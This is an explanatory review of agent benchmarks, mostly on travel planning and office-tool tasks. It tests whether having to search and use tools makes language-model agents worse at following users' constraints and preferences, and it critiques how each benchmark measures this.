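# The Retrieval-Reasoning Trade-off: Does Searching and Using Tools Make Language-Model Agents Worse at Following Instructions?

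## How an agent searches before it plans, and what could go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that reads text and continues it. Without tools, it can draw only on its training and what the user typed. A language-model agent is an LLM running in a loop with tools. It can search the web, query a database or run another program, read the result and decide what to do next. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Agents plan trips, write software and compile research reports, and most of these jobs begin with gathering information.

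The retrieval-reasoning trade-off is the hypothesis that having to search for information makes an agent worse at following the user's instructions. *VeriTrip* (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a test of travel-planning agents, uses the phrase and states that "the cognitive load of autonomous retrieval significantly erodes instruction retention". *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already remarked that agents, like people, seem to have a limited "cognitive capacity" and do worse when they multitask. If the hypothesis is right, an assistant that does its own research is less reliable at respecting a budget or an allergy than one that is given the facts at the start.

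### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works, and other agents work in much the same way. Software around the model assembles a prompt and splits it into tokens, the chunks of text (often a short word or part of a longer one) that a model reads and writes. The model then writes either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, a request in a fixed format for an outside program to do something. The software carries out the request, appends the output, called the observation, to the prompt, and runs the model again on the full prompt. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user.

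The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token: standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier steps and every observation. Its maximum length, the context window, includes both what the model reads and what it writes. An agent that makes hundreds of calls in one turn can fill this window. Codex guards against this by compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter list of items once the conversation passes a set length.

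Researchers often use a version of the loop known as ReAct, in which the model writes a short piece of reasoning before each call. With *q* for the user's request, *τ* for reasoning, *a* for an action and *o* for an observation, a run of *T* steps is

$$H_T = (q, \tau_1, a_1, o_1, \dots, \tau_T, a_T)$$

The last action is the plan itself, so no observation follows it. The request appears once, ahead of all the rest.

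### One request, step by step

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to plan three days in Appleton, Wisconsin, for one person travelling from St. Petersburg, Florida, for no more than 1,200 dollars. The agent worked in TravelPlanner's sandbox, a local database of flights, rooms, restaurants and sights, and made eight tool calls before it wrote a plan. For illustration, suppose the user also requires every meal to be vegetarian and would like a slow pace.

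| Step | Tool call | Observation | Requirement it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Driving distance to Appleton, then Milwaukee, then Green Bay | No route found, three times | None |
| 4 | Flight out, 19 March | One flight, 542 dollars | Budget |
| 5 | Flight back, 21 March | One flight, 332 dollars | Budget |
| 6 | Rooms in Appleton | 14 places, with prices, house rules and minimum stays | Budget |
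| 7 | Sights in Appleton | 20 attractions, with addresses | Pace |
| 8 | Restaurants in Appleton | 36 restaurants, with average cost and cuisines | Budget, diet |
| 9 | None | None: the model writes the plan | All |

The plan combined the two flights, two nights at 64 dollars and three cheap meals, for a total of about 1,045 dollars. To stay within the budget, the model had to add up prices from four separate observations and compare the total with a limit the user had stated before any of them appeared. Meeting the dietary requirement would take more work, because the restaurant list gives cuisines but not menus. None of the observations relates to the slow pace, which should lead the agent to plan only two sights for the middle day, and the list of twenty attractions contains no reason to stop at two.

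As an agent works, the user's request stays near the top of the prompt, and the model writes further and further away from it. In Codex, the prompt starts with a system message, tool definitions and general instructions, followed by notes on permissions and the working environment, and then the user's message. Codex adds everything the agent does afterwards to the end. Each new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the old one, which OpenAI intends so that it can reuse the computation it has already done.

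Wu and colleagues collected 1,198 successful runs by the model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking on requests of this kind. The runs averaged 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens. The final plan took about 1,230 of those tokens, leaving roughly 1,000 for each round of reasoning, call and observation. The original Appleton request is 38 words long, perhaps 60 tokens, or roughly half of one percent of an average run. These runs are short and use tidy database rows. In VeriTrip, where agents search and open web documents, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 37 calls on complex requests.

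Distance from the request doesn't necessarily do harm by itself, since the model can still read the request at every step through attention, the mechanism by which each token draws on earlier ones. But compaction replaces earlier text with a summary, and if the summary leaves out the user's wish for a slow pace, the model can no longer read it. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later.

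### Constraints, preferences and following instructions

A constraint is a requirement that a plan must meet to be acceptable, such as the budget or the diet. A preference is something the user would like but does not require, such as the slow pace. Instruction-following is how well the output satisfies the user's stated constraints and preferences, regardless of whether its facts are right. A 1,500-dollar plan with a real hotel and real flights has correct facts but exceeds the budget. A plan built around a vegetarian restaurant that does not exist respects the diet but gets a fact wrong.

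Published papers draw these lines in different places, which affects how to read their numbers. TravelPlanner scores cuisine as a "hard constraint" even where the user calls it a preference. VeriTrip's example of a budget check lets a trip with a $2,000 limit cost up to $3,000. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025), a paper on training models to follow instructions, calls a requirement "hard" if a program can check it and "soft" if a judging model has to, regardless of what the user would think of a violation. A vegetarian diet might well be soft by that standard. The paper also gives the usual formal definition, in which an instruction is a task description together with a set of constraints, and a model follows it only if the output meets every constraint.

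Agents often have many constraints to follow. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications and found an average of 11.9 constraints per instruction. Some of these limit tool use, such as which functions the model may call and with what arguments.

### Two ways to score the same plans

The per-constraint pass rate is the share of all single constraints that the plans meet. The all-constraint pass rate is the share of plans that meet every constraint that applies to them. Xie and colleagues call these the micro and macro rates and define them, for a set of plans *P* in which plan *p* has constraints *C<sub>p</sub>*, as

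$$\text{micro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \sum_{c \in C_p} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets } c]}{\sum_{p \in P} |C_p|}, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{\sum_{p \in P} \mathbb{1}[p \text{ meets all of } C_p]}{|P|}$$

If four plans have five constraints each and together satisfy 16 of the 20, the per-constraint rate is 80 percent. Three of the plans are fully correct if all four misses fall in the same plan, but none are if each plan has one miss.

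If an agent's failures on different constraints are independent, the share of its plans that meet every constraint is the product of its success rates on each one. An agent that meets each of ten constraints 95 percent of the time meets all ten in about 60 percent of its plans (0.95<sup>10</sup>). At 90 percent each, it meets all ten in about 35 percent. A five-point drop on each constraint therefore lowers the whole-plan rate by about 25 points, so a reported collapse may reflect only a small drop in how often the agent meets each constraint.

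Whether failures are independent depends on the task. Vasileva, in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 14 models on writing tasks with one to twelve constraints and found almost no correlation between failures (0.017 on average), though scores levelled off near 16 percent instead of falling towards zero. When models had to pick objects out of images, the correlation was 0.89, and a model that misread the scene tended to fail all the constraints together. Failures seem to cluster in AGENTIF as well. OpenAI's o1-mini met 59.8 percent of single constraints and followed 26.9 percent of instructions completely. If failures were independent, it would completely follow only about 0.2 percent of instructions with the average of 11.9 constraints. Part of that difference must come from instructions with few constraints, which are easier to follow in full.

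Models also follow a constraint less reliably when the prompt contains others. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tried to predict how often a model would follow all ten instructions in a prompt by multiplying the rates at which it followed each one. The predictions were off by 0.34 on average when those rates came from prompts with only one instruction, and by 0.02 when they came from prompts with all ten. In their coding test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines of Python under a maximum length 97 percent of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2 percent of the time when there were five others. Compliance fell even though no model in these tests searched for anything, so a comparison between agents that search and agents that do not has to keep the number of constraints the same.

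### The search gap and the hypothesis

That comparison has two arms. In the supplied-information condition, testers give the model the facts or tools it needs, and it only has to plan or act. In the autonomous condition, the model faces the same task and has to find them itself. The search gap is the difference in score:

$$\text{search gap} = S_{\text{supplied}} - S_{\text{autonomous}}$$

A positive gap means the agent did worse when it had to search. The size of the gap depends on which score is used. In the example above, the same agent would show a gap of five points by the per-constraint rate and twenty-five by the all-constraint rate.

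The hypothesis is that a model given the same request and the same information satisfies fewer of the user's constraints and preferences when it has to find that information than when someone else has put it into the context, and that the effort of finding it is the cause. This is hard to test mainly because an agent that searches for itself usually ends up with different material from what the testers would have supplied. An ordinary search gap therefore reflects both the effect of searching and the quality of what the agent found, while the hypothesis concerns only the first.

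Factual errors are one thing that can be confused with failures to follow instructions. An agent may retrieve an outdated price or copy a departure time incorrectly, and a careful scorer counts that only as a factual error. Factual accuracy and instruction-following can move in opposite directions. Xu and colleagues found that every model they tested got more of its facts right on complex requests than on simple ones but satisfied fewer preferences, although the complex requests also had more preferences to satisfy. The two kinds of error are harder to separate when a wrong price makes an unaffordable trip look affordable.

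Agents may also search too little. On three-day trips in TravelPlanner, an agent running GPT-4-Turbo averaged 0.7 flight searches, while the reference plans needed two. An agent that never looks up the return flight can keep to a budget only by luck, however well it reasons. Searching more would fix this, but under the trade-off hypothesis it should also make the agent worse at following instructions. *LifePlanner* (2026), a benchmark built on social-media data, reports these problems separately. On its level-two tasks, agents scored 86.4 percent for reporting retrieved facts faithfully but only 64.6 percent for basing decisions on the evidence they needed, because they often decided early or ran out of permitted calls. Even when they had the relevant evidence, they often failed to turn it into a plan that met every constraint, and only this failure resembles what the hypothesis describes.

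Then there is plain length. If a task takes *N* steps, each fails independently with probability *ε*, and one failure ruins the result, the chance of success is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le e^{-\varepsilon N}$$

as *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives. At an error rate of one percent, ten steps succeed 90 percent of the time and forty steps 67 percent. An agent that searches takes more steps than one that only plans, and would score lower for that reason alone with its planning fully intact. For the trade-off to be real, the planning step itself has to get worse because of the searching before it.

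A failed run that Wu and colleagues print in full shows how hard it is to tell these causes apart. Two travellers going from New York to Charleston asked for French, Mediterranean, Mexican and Chinese food. The agent made five tool calls, one of which returned 62 restaurants. In its final reasoning step it named all four cuisines and stated that it had covered them, but the plan contained no Chinese restaurant. The run was short, and the request was still in the model's context, since the model had just repeated it. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to high "cognitive load". They may be right, but models also miss cuisines when they don't have to search. When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo all the information it needed, it met the cuisine requirement only about half the time. Wu and colleagues report no run in which their agent was given the same 62 restaurants without having to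 search for them, so we can't tell whether searching caused the omission.

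## Travel planning: agents that search against agents given the facts

Most tests that bear on the hypothesis involve planning a trip. This requires prices, timetables and opening hours that a model can't know from its training, and a program can check many of the traveller's requirements. Only two of the seven benchmarks below compare agents that search with models that already have the facts. A third, VeriTrip, removes one small part of the search. The other four test only agents that search, so they can show what goes wrong but not whether searching caused it.

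### Harder requests and fewer satisfied preferences

Xu and colleagues, who built VeriTrip, make the boldest claim for the hypothesis. In their conclusion, they rename the retrieval-reasoning trade-off a "perception-reasoning trade-off". Their agents search a frozen collection of 8,210 web documents and 4,146 images covering 15 cities in China and the United States. An agent can search text or images, open a document or look up restaurants, and must return a day-by-day itinerary with flight or train numbers, hotels, times and prices. A program compares these details with a database that the agent can't see. It then checks whether the plan follows rules such as the budget and satisfies the user's preferences about food, sights, rooms and transport.

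The 228 requests come in three levels of difficulty. Simple requests have one or two travellers and one to four preferences, while complex ones have up to eight of each. All eleven models made more tool calls, got more facts right and satisfied fewer preferences on complex requests than on simple ones. The table gives results for five of the models, with the figure for simple requests first and complex requests second.

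| Model | Tool calls | Facts correct (%) | Budget and scheduling rules met (%) | Preferences satisfied (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 → 37 | 62.8 → 68.6 | 89.4 → 85.8 | 64.1 → 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8 → 11 | 48.2 → 51.4 | 88.0 → 80.1 | 45.2 → 32.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 19 → 29 | 41.3 → 45.6 | 84.3 → 79.1 | 66.5 → 36.5 |
| o3 | 25 → 31 | 46.8 → 53.4 | 87.8 → 82.5 | 55.4 → 27.6 |
| o4-mini | 12 → 19 | 40.2 → 49.0 | 85.5 → 76.2 | 50.8 → 21.9 |

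Xu and colleagues argue that agents check single facts well, but that doing so leaves them "insufficient capacity" to verify that a place has the attributes the user asked for. They think the problem is worst in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, because these models focus too much on checking facts.

Some of the results fit this account. The three reasoning models lost between 26 and 29 points on preferences, while the other eight lost 17 on average. The three models whose tool calls increased the most (Qwen3-VL-235B, o4-mini and o3) also lost the most on preferences. But a longer trip for more people takes more searching and is also harder to plan, so more searching would accompany lower scores even if searching did no harm. The agents also aren't especially good at grounding facts. On complex requests, only the two Claude models got more than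 54 percent of them right.

The scoring probably makes the drop look larger than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 64.10 percent on simple requests is exactly 50 out of 78, and its 50.00 percent on complex ones is 37 out of 74. This suggests that the score counts whole plans and treats undelivered plans as failures. Claude delivered 54 valid plans for simple requests and 57 for complex ones, so 93 percent of its delivered plans for simple requests satisfied the user's preferences, compared with 65 percent for complex ones. If a simple request has two preferences, a complex one has five, and failures are independent, Claude's success rate on each preference only has to fall from about 96 to 92 percent to produce this result. The same calculation for o3 gives a fall from about 92 to 84 percent. That may still be a real decline, but it is much smaller than the "collapse" that Xu and colleagues describe,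 and some of it could come from having more preferences to satisfy at once.

Comparing models doesn't support the hypothesis either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the most and satisfied the most preferences on complex requests, while GPT-4o-mini made only 10 calls and satisfied them in 6.8 percent of cases. This is weak evidence, because a more capable model may be better at both searching and following instructions. But it shows that an agent can make nearly 40 calls and still follow instructions better than one that makes 10.

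### Recognising a place from a photograph

A second experiment comes closer to testing the cause. Many VeriTrip requests contain a cropped photograph of a sight or restaurant instead of its name, so the agent has to identify the place. Xu and colleagues tested three models on the photographs without an image-search tool, on the photographs with the tool, and on requests with the place named. The table shows how often the plans satisfied the user's preferences.

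| Model | Photograph, no image search | Photograph and image search | Place named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% | 17.5% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o | 43.9% | 42.5% | 63.2% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 49.5% | 55.4% | 74.6% |

Models scored 19 to 29 points higher when given the name of the place than when given the photograph and image search. The difference is still 20 to 30 points among the plans that each model delivered, so undelivered plans don't explain it. Xu and colleagues conclude that identifying the place from the photograph takes up reasoning that the agent would otherwise use for the plan.

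A simpler explanation is that some agents never found out what the user wanted to see, rather than neglecting it because they were busy. One preference the program checks is whether the plan includes every sight the user asked to see. An agent that misidentifies the photograph of a sight will leave that sight out and fail the check, however well it remembers the rest of the request. In one failure that Xu and colleagues print, o3 was given a photograph of Wudaoying Hutong, an alley in Beijing. It recognised the type of street but not the street itself, and recommended visiting "hutongs" in general. In another, an agent planning a trip to Boston mistook a photograph of the Griffith Observatory in Los Angeles for a viewing platform in Boston.

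The first two columns of the table also count against the limited-capacity explanation. An agent with an image-search tool must carry out an extra step and read extra results. If that work used up capacity needed for planning, adding the tool should lower the score. It lowered GPT-4o's score by 1.4 points but raised the other two models' scores by 1.8 and 5.9. However, the tool also helps the agent identify the place, which could hide any harm to planning. Scoring only the preferences unrelated to the photograph, such as room type, would separate the two effects, but the published scores combine all the preferences.

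Xu and colleagues unexpectedly found that GPT-4o got more of its facts right when it had to search to identify the place in a photograph (56.1 percent) than when the request named the place (52.6 percent). Qwen-VL-Max showed a similar difference, and GPT-4o-mini showed almost none. The suggested reason is that a model tends to answer from memory when it is given a familiar name, but has to look things up when it is given an unfamiliar picture.

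In a third experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced misleading pages about attractions with neutral ones, which kept the collection about the same size. The misleading pages lowered GPT-4o's preference score by 5.6 points and Qwen-VL-Max's by 9.2 points, but barely changed GPT-4o-mini's. So bad search results can lower a preference score without any extra searching, and an ordinary comparison between searching and not searching would include this effect.

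### Supplying the facts

VeriTrip has no condition in which the agent starts with all the facts, but TravelPlanner has had one since 2024. In the mode Xie and colleagues call two-stage, an agent searches the sandbox database, saves what it finds in a notebook, and then calls a planner to write the itinerary. In the sole-planning mode, the testers give the model the information and it only has to write the plan.

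On 1,000 test requests, GPT-4-Turbo met 10.5 percent of the user's constraints when it had to search and 44.3 percent when it was given the information, a gap of about 34 points. It met all of the user's constraints in 5.5 percent of plans when it had to search and 23.1 percent when it didn't, a gap of about 18 points. The share of plans that also met commonsense requirements, such as not visiting the same attraction twice, was 0.6 percent with search and 4.4 percent without. The table breaks down the results for the hardest requests.

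| GPT-4-Turbo, hardest requests | Agent searches | Information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Within budget | 4.4% | 25.1% |
| Cuisine | 11.4% | 46.7% |
| Room type | 13.8% | 56.7% |
| House rules for the room | 11.3% | 43.6% |
| Means of transport | 18.6% | 77.5% |
| No invented details | 33.9% | 79.3% |
| No key information missing | 58.0% | 96.2% |
| Minimum length of stay | 51.1% | 30.1% |

The remark about limited "cognitive capacity" comes from this comparison. When Xie and colleagues examined the gap, however, they attributed it to incomplete information gathering, which on their account is where most of the failures began. On seven-day trips, the agent saved results from an average of 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 driving-distance searches, while the reference plans needed four of each. It then invented the missing details or left them out.

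A crowded context is unlikely to have caused the gap. According to the agent's instructions, the planner has access only to what is in the notebook, so it writes the plan without reading the failed searches and earlier reasoning. But the agent has to copy the user's request into its call to the planner, and it could drop a requirement if it shortened the request. Xie and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

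The two modes also differ in how the destination cities are chosen. In the sole-planning mode, the testers took the cities from a plan that a person had already written, so the model started with cities for which a valid plan was known to exist. On a five-day or seven-day trip, where the user names only a state, the searching agent had to choose two or three cities itself, and these might not have suitable connections. Some of the gap must therefore come from giving the sole-planning model part of the answer along with the facts.

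Missing searches may not explain the whole gap between agents that searched and models given the information. Agents saved between 75 and 90 percent of the restaurant lists that the reference plans needed, yet on the hardest requests they met the cuisine requirement only about a quarter as often as models given the information. Invented details account for some of this, because an invented restaurant can't pass a check on its cuisine. If we assume that only plans without invented details could pass, the cuisine rate among those plans was about 34 percent for agents that searched and 59 percent for models given the information. The remaining 25 points could come from worse planning after a search or from the lists that the agents failed to save. On one row of the table, the minimum length of stay, searching agents broke the rule less often, perhaps because a plan that names no room can't break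 it.

GPT-4-Turbo also planned poorly when it was given all the information. It met 44.3 percent of the user's constraints, while a simple program that picks the cheapest option each time met 52.4 percent. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes used the same flight number for the outward and return journeys. These results are from early 2024, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap is between current agents that search and those given the facts.

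*ItinBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison. Each request is for a two- to four-day trip in Philadelphia with six to ten preferences, and the models choose from 500 restaurants, 105 hotels and 322 attractions. A plan counts as valid if it contains no invented places, leaves nothing out and passes at least 75 percent of the checks on preferences. In three of the conditions, the models also have to keep the route short. One puts the whole dataset in the model's context, another supplies only the places that fit the user's preferences, and in the last an agent has to find suitable places with search tools. The table shows the percentage of valid plans in each.

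| Model | Whole dataset supplied | Matching places supplied | Agent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 51.0% | 26.3% |
| Mistral Large | 0.0% | 66.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 52.5% | 57.0% |
| o1 | 4.0% | 42.0% | 42.3% |

For four of the five models, searching made almost no difference compared with being given the matching places. Mistral Large did 2.7 points worse when it searched, and the other three did slightly better. The rates for single preferences are even closer, and GPT-4o scored 93.1 percent both with and without searching. Only Llama 3.1 8B, by far the smallest of the open models, did much worse when it searched. It invented places in 38 percent of its plans when it searched and 21 percent when it did not, and in some runs it got stuck repeating its tool calls. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with three of the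 models on a smaller dataset for Santa Barbara. When the models searched, Llama fell from 43 to 28 percent, o1 stayed at about 42, and Gemini rose from 13 to 17.

The largest difference in the table is between giving the models the whole dataset and giving them only the matching places, neither of which involved searching. With the whole dataset, almost none of their plans were valid. The best result was 18 percent, which o1 reached when it didn't have to keep the route short. With only the matching places, the best score rose to 66.7 percent. The models had every fact they needed in both cases, but with the whole dataset they had to pick out the relevant ones from several hundred places.

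The gap between agents that search and agents given the facts therefore depends on what the testers supply. By searching, GPT-4o gained 4.5 points over a model given only the matching places and 53 points over a model given the whole dataset. An agent that searches well narrows the options before it starts to plan, which can help it follow instructions. TravelPlanner's gap was large because its agents searched badly and because, when the facts were supplied, people had already made some of the choices.

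ItinBench has two features that favour the searching agent. Its tools accept preferences directly, so an agent can ask for hotels with a moderate price and a good location and get back only those that match, whereas open web pages would require much more reading. And as in TravelPlanner, the agent gathers information in a notebook and then calls a separate planner. The small gap therefore shows that a competent model can plan well from what it has found with good tools. Many agents instead have to plan at the end of a long context full of their own searches, and the result doesn't show how well the same model would do that. Neither benchmark includes a replay control, which would give a fresh model exactly the material that an agent found. All five models in ItinBench date from 2024.

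### Missed facts and broken constraints in newer tests

The remaining benchmarks include newer models but have no supplied-information condition. Their value lies in the detail with which they sort failures.

In *DEEPPLANNING*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, that require a schedule accurate to the minute and an itemised budget. They adjusted the database so that each task has exactly one best solution. Some constraints appear only during the search, such as an attraction that is closed on the planned day. An agent may make up to 400 tool calls.

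OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, made about 224 tool calls per trip. It satisfied every personal requirement in 83.3 percent of its plans, the highest rate of the 25 configurations tested, but only 35.0 percent of its plans were correct in every respect. Scores on the travel tasks generally rose with the number of tool calls. This is evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis, in which the agents that search most would be the worst at following the user's requests. But better models may search more because they are better, so we can't conclude that searching helped.

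Comparing one model with its reasoning mode on and off avoids that problem. Claude Opus 4.5 satisfied every personal requirement in 70.9 percent of plans with the mode on, up from 58.8 percent with it off, and made slightly fewer tool calls (72.9 on average, down from 79.5). The extra reasoning seems to have made the searches more useful, with no obvious trade-off between reasoning and searching.

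Zhang and colleagues also went through 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, including 80 from the travel tasks, and labelled the errors. Their labels match the distinctions that matter for the hypothesis:

- The agent never made a necessary search, such as checking the travel time between two sights.
- It found a fact but misreported it, for example by writing 150 yuan for a price of 100.
- It had the right information but broke a requirement that the user had stated.
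- It missed a constraint that the user hadn't stated, such as booking four people on a flight with two seats left.
- Its decisions were reasonable one by one but didn't fit together, so that activities overlapped or the trip repeated the same type of restaurant.

The travel runs contained 101 errors of the last type and 86 involving unstated constraints, and some runs had more than one error. So the agent's main trouble was making a consistent plan out of many connected decisions. Scores also fell as trips grew from two days to seven, and longer trips require both more searching and more decisions that have to agree. The labels show what went wrong in a run, but we would need to run the same tasks with the facts supplied to know how many of these errors would have happened without searching.

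*LifePlanner* scores the agent's searches as well as its answer. It has 667 requests about ten square kilometres of a city, with 3,600 places and about 200,000 social-media posts and comments. Each agent can make up to 30 tool calls. On the hardest trip-design tasks, GPT-5.4 did best, passing 10 of 35 (28.6 percent). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models each passed nine, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed five. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in early 2026, so these results may understate what newer models can do.

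On the hardest level, agents scored higher for faithful reporting than for finding the needed evidence, which suggests that they missed facts more often than they distorted them. This inference depends on how the evidence score was calculated. The text of *LifePlanner* describes the score as the share of the required information that the agent found, but the printed formula divides by the number of items the agent retrieved. If the formula is correct, an agent that retrieved many irrelevant posts would score badly even if it found everything it needed.

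More searching did not reliably fix the problem. Qwen3.5-27B used 191,200 tokens per task, compared with 75,200 for GLM-5.1, another open model. Yet Qwen3.5-27B passed fewer tasks overall, if we weight the two models' scores by the number of tasks in each category. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the fewest tokens and often stopped before it had enough evidence. Most failed tool calls came from queries that were too broad or didn't match the evidence. One agent kept searching with the wrong tag until it had used all its calls.

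Other agents failed even though they had the evidence they needed. In one published example, the agent had to visit several shops with different closing times, and it chose the shortest route without considering which shop would close first. Ignoring a constraint in this way is a different fault from missing evidence, which happened in other runs. *LifePlanner* reports separate average scores for evidence and constraints, so we can't tell how often an agent with complete evidence still produced a bad plan.

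### Preferences that agents ignore

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of an ignored preference. Each agent receives a profile of the traveller, including budget, interests, mobility and preferred pace, and then plans a trip over several turns of conversation. It can use 11 tools to look up information on 40 Chinese cities. The benchmark has 153 conversations and covers 18 models.

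When a plan was the right response, the plans that Gemini 3.1 Pro produced scored 0.90 out of 1 for the user's explicit constraints and 0.64 for the preferences in the profile. GPT-5.4's scored 0.81 and 0.59. Gemini's plans scored at least 0.95 on each of dates, party size, hotels and budget. They scored somewhat lower on restaurants (0.84), transport (0.82) and attractions (0.81), which take more searching. Comfort and pace scored 0.39, and 99 percent of the plans had a problem such as a crowded schedule, too little rest or tight connections.

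Missing facts are unlikely to explain the packed schedules, because the traveller's preferred pace is in the agent's context from the start. The agent might need to look up travel times to build a relaxed schedule, but it mainly needs to plan fewer activities. Searching may distract it, but a failure in 99 percent of plans looks more like a general tendency to fill the day than like forgetting the profile during a long search. The scoring may also be strict. Chen and colleagues turn each profile into precise rules that the agent never sees, and a plan could break one of them while still seeming relaxed enough to a real traveller. They could test whether searching plays any part by giving the same model the profile and all the facts, then checking whether it still packed the schedule.

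Trip+ also measures whether agents keep to earlier requirements as the conversation goes on. In conversations where the user's needs changed, Gemini's score for preserving earlier requirements had fallen to 0.71 by the fourth turn. The hypothesis predicts this kind of decline, but each turn adds requirements as well as searches, and models follow single constraints less reliably when there are more of them. Chen and colleagues found no clear relation between the number of tool calls and the quality of the plan on the first turn, when agents do most of their planning.

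In other cases, an agent seems to ignore a preference because it stopped searching too early. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on planning trips to 20 US national parks. A simulated user gradually reveals the requirements and wants the best plan by some measure, such as the lowest price or the most features from a wish list. The researchers worked out every possible plan in advance, so they could check whether a recommendation met all the constraints and whether it was among the best 10 percent of the plans that did. For every model, the share of recommendations that passed the second check was about 20 percentage points lower than the share that passed the first.

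Qin and colleagues conclude that agents settle for a workable plan instead of looking for the best one. An agent can recommend the cheapest hotel only if it has looked at enough hotels. If it stopped at the first one that met the constraints, it needed to search more. If a cheaper hotel was already in its search results and it recommended another, it lost track of what the user wanted. Both mistakes give the same final score, so telling them apart requires a record of what the agent saw.

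## Office work, personal memory and shopping: does the gap appear elsewhere?

Outside travel, the clearest search gap comes from office work, where agents that had to look for their tools did worse than agents that started with them. A test of personal memory also compares two conditions, but they differ in the user's requests as well as in how agents reach their memories. The tests of phone assistants and shopping agents don't compare agents that search with agents that don't. They show that agents often fail to do what a particular user wants, which could happen with or without a search.

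### Finding the right tools

*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) simulates a software company in which agents can do every job through specialised tools. The tools follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to outside software. Each of the 18,505 tools performs a single operation, such as sending a message or merging a code change, and their descriptions don't all fit in a model's context window. Almost 17,000 of the tools belong to Microsoft's cloud platform Azure, and the rest belong to four programs for chat, files, code and project management.

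Six models attempted 175 office tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent worked through a text-based web browser. In the second, it had to find its tools by describing what it needed to a search function, which returned the tools with the most similar descriptions, five at a time by default. In the third, the testers gave it a short list of tools that were sufficient for the task, 6.5 on average. Half of the score is for partial progress, and the agent gets the other half only if it completes the whole task.

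| Model | Browser | Finds tools | Given tools | Search gap | Extra cost of finding tools | Listed tools found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2 | 52.3 | 54.5 | 2.1 | 29% | 59% |
| o3 | 30.5 | 45.4 | 50.6 | 5.2 | 28% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.1 | 48.8 | 56.4 | 7.6 | 29% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 8.6 | 2% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.7 | 37.1 | 46.8 | 9.7 | 34% | 45% |
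| GPT-5-mini | 33.4 | 32.1 | 49.3 | 17.2 | 53% | 33% |

Compared with using the browser, agents gained 13.79 points on average when they had the right tools from the start and 5.39 points when they had to find them. The search gap is the difference between these gains, 8.4 points, since each gain also reflects that a browser is a clumsier way to do the same work. This gap measures something narrower than the one in the travel tests, because the testers supplied only tools, and agents in both conditions still had to look up facts such as the contents of a message or a bug report.

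Esfandiarpoor and colleagues then read the runs on 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 completed with the given tools but failed when it had to find them. The percentages they report are shares of these 24 tasks, and not of all 175 tasks or of all GPT-4.1's failures:

- On 12 tasks (50 percent), the agent found the right tools but didn't follow the detailed instructions. Asked to delete every code repository, for example, it deleted only some of them. On another task it ignored the format that the user wanted for a spreadsheet.
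- On 8 tasks (33 percent), it found tools that looked suitable and strayed from the instructions to use them. One task required a direct message to a colleague, but the agent first came across a tool for posting in a channel, so it posted there and tagged the colleague.
- On 3 tasks (12.5 percent), it didn't find the tools it needed, admitted this and stopped.
- The remaining task failed for another reason.

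In the 12 tasks where the agent had the right tools, it missed details that the user had spelled out, even though it had completed the same tasks in the other condition. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for the hypothesis outside travel. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues "speculate" that the "increased cognitive load and context length" from searching weakened the agent's ability to follow instructions, but they did not test this.

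Some of these failures may be due to chance. GPT-4.1 completed 63 tasks with the given tools and 48 when it had to find them. If it failed 24 of those 63 when it had to search, it must also have completed about nine others that it had failed with the given tools. Searching is unlikely to have helped with all nine, so GPT-4.1's results probably vary between runs. A split of 24 to 9 is too uneven to be due to chance alone. But GPT-4.1 might well fail some of the 24 tasks on a second attempt with the given tools, and the published analysis doesn't include a second attempt.

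The two conditions also differ in ways unrelated to effort. An agent given a short list of the right tools also gets a hint about how to do the task. For one task that involves messaging a colleague, the list includes tools for opening and reading direct conversations, so the agent has less reason to post in a public channel. Only the searching agents got an extra page of instructions, which included advice to try three or four approaches before giving up and to look for a tool with "similar functionality" if they couldn't get one to work. This advice makes sense for an agent searching thousands of tools, but it may also have encouraged GPT-4.1 to settle for a near match.

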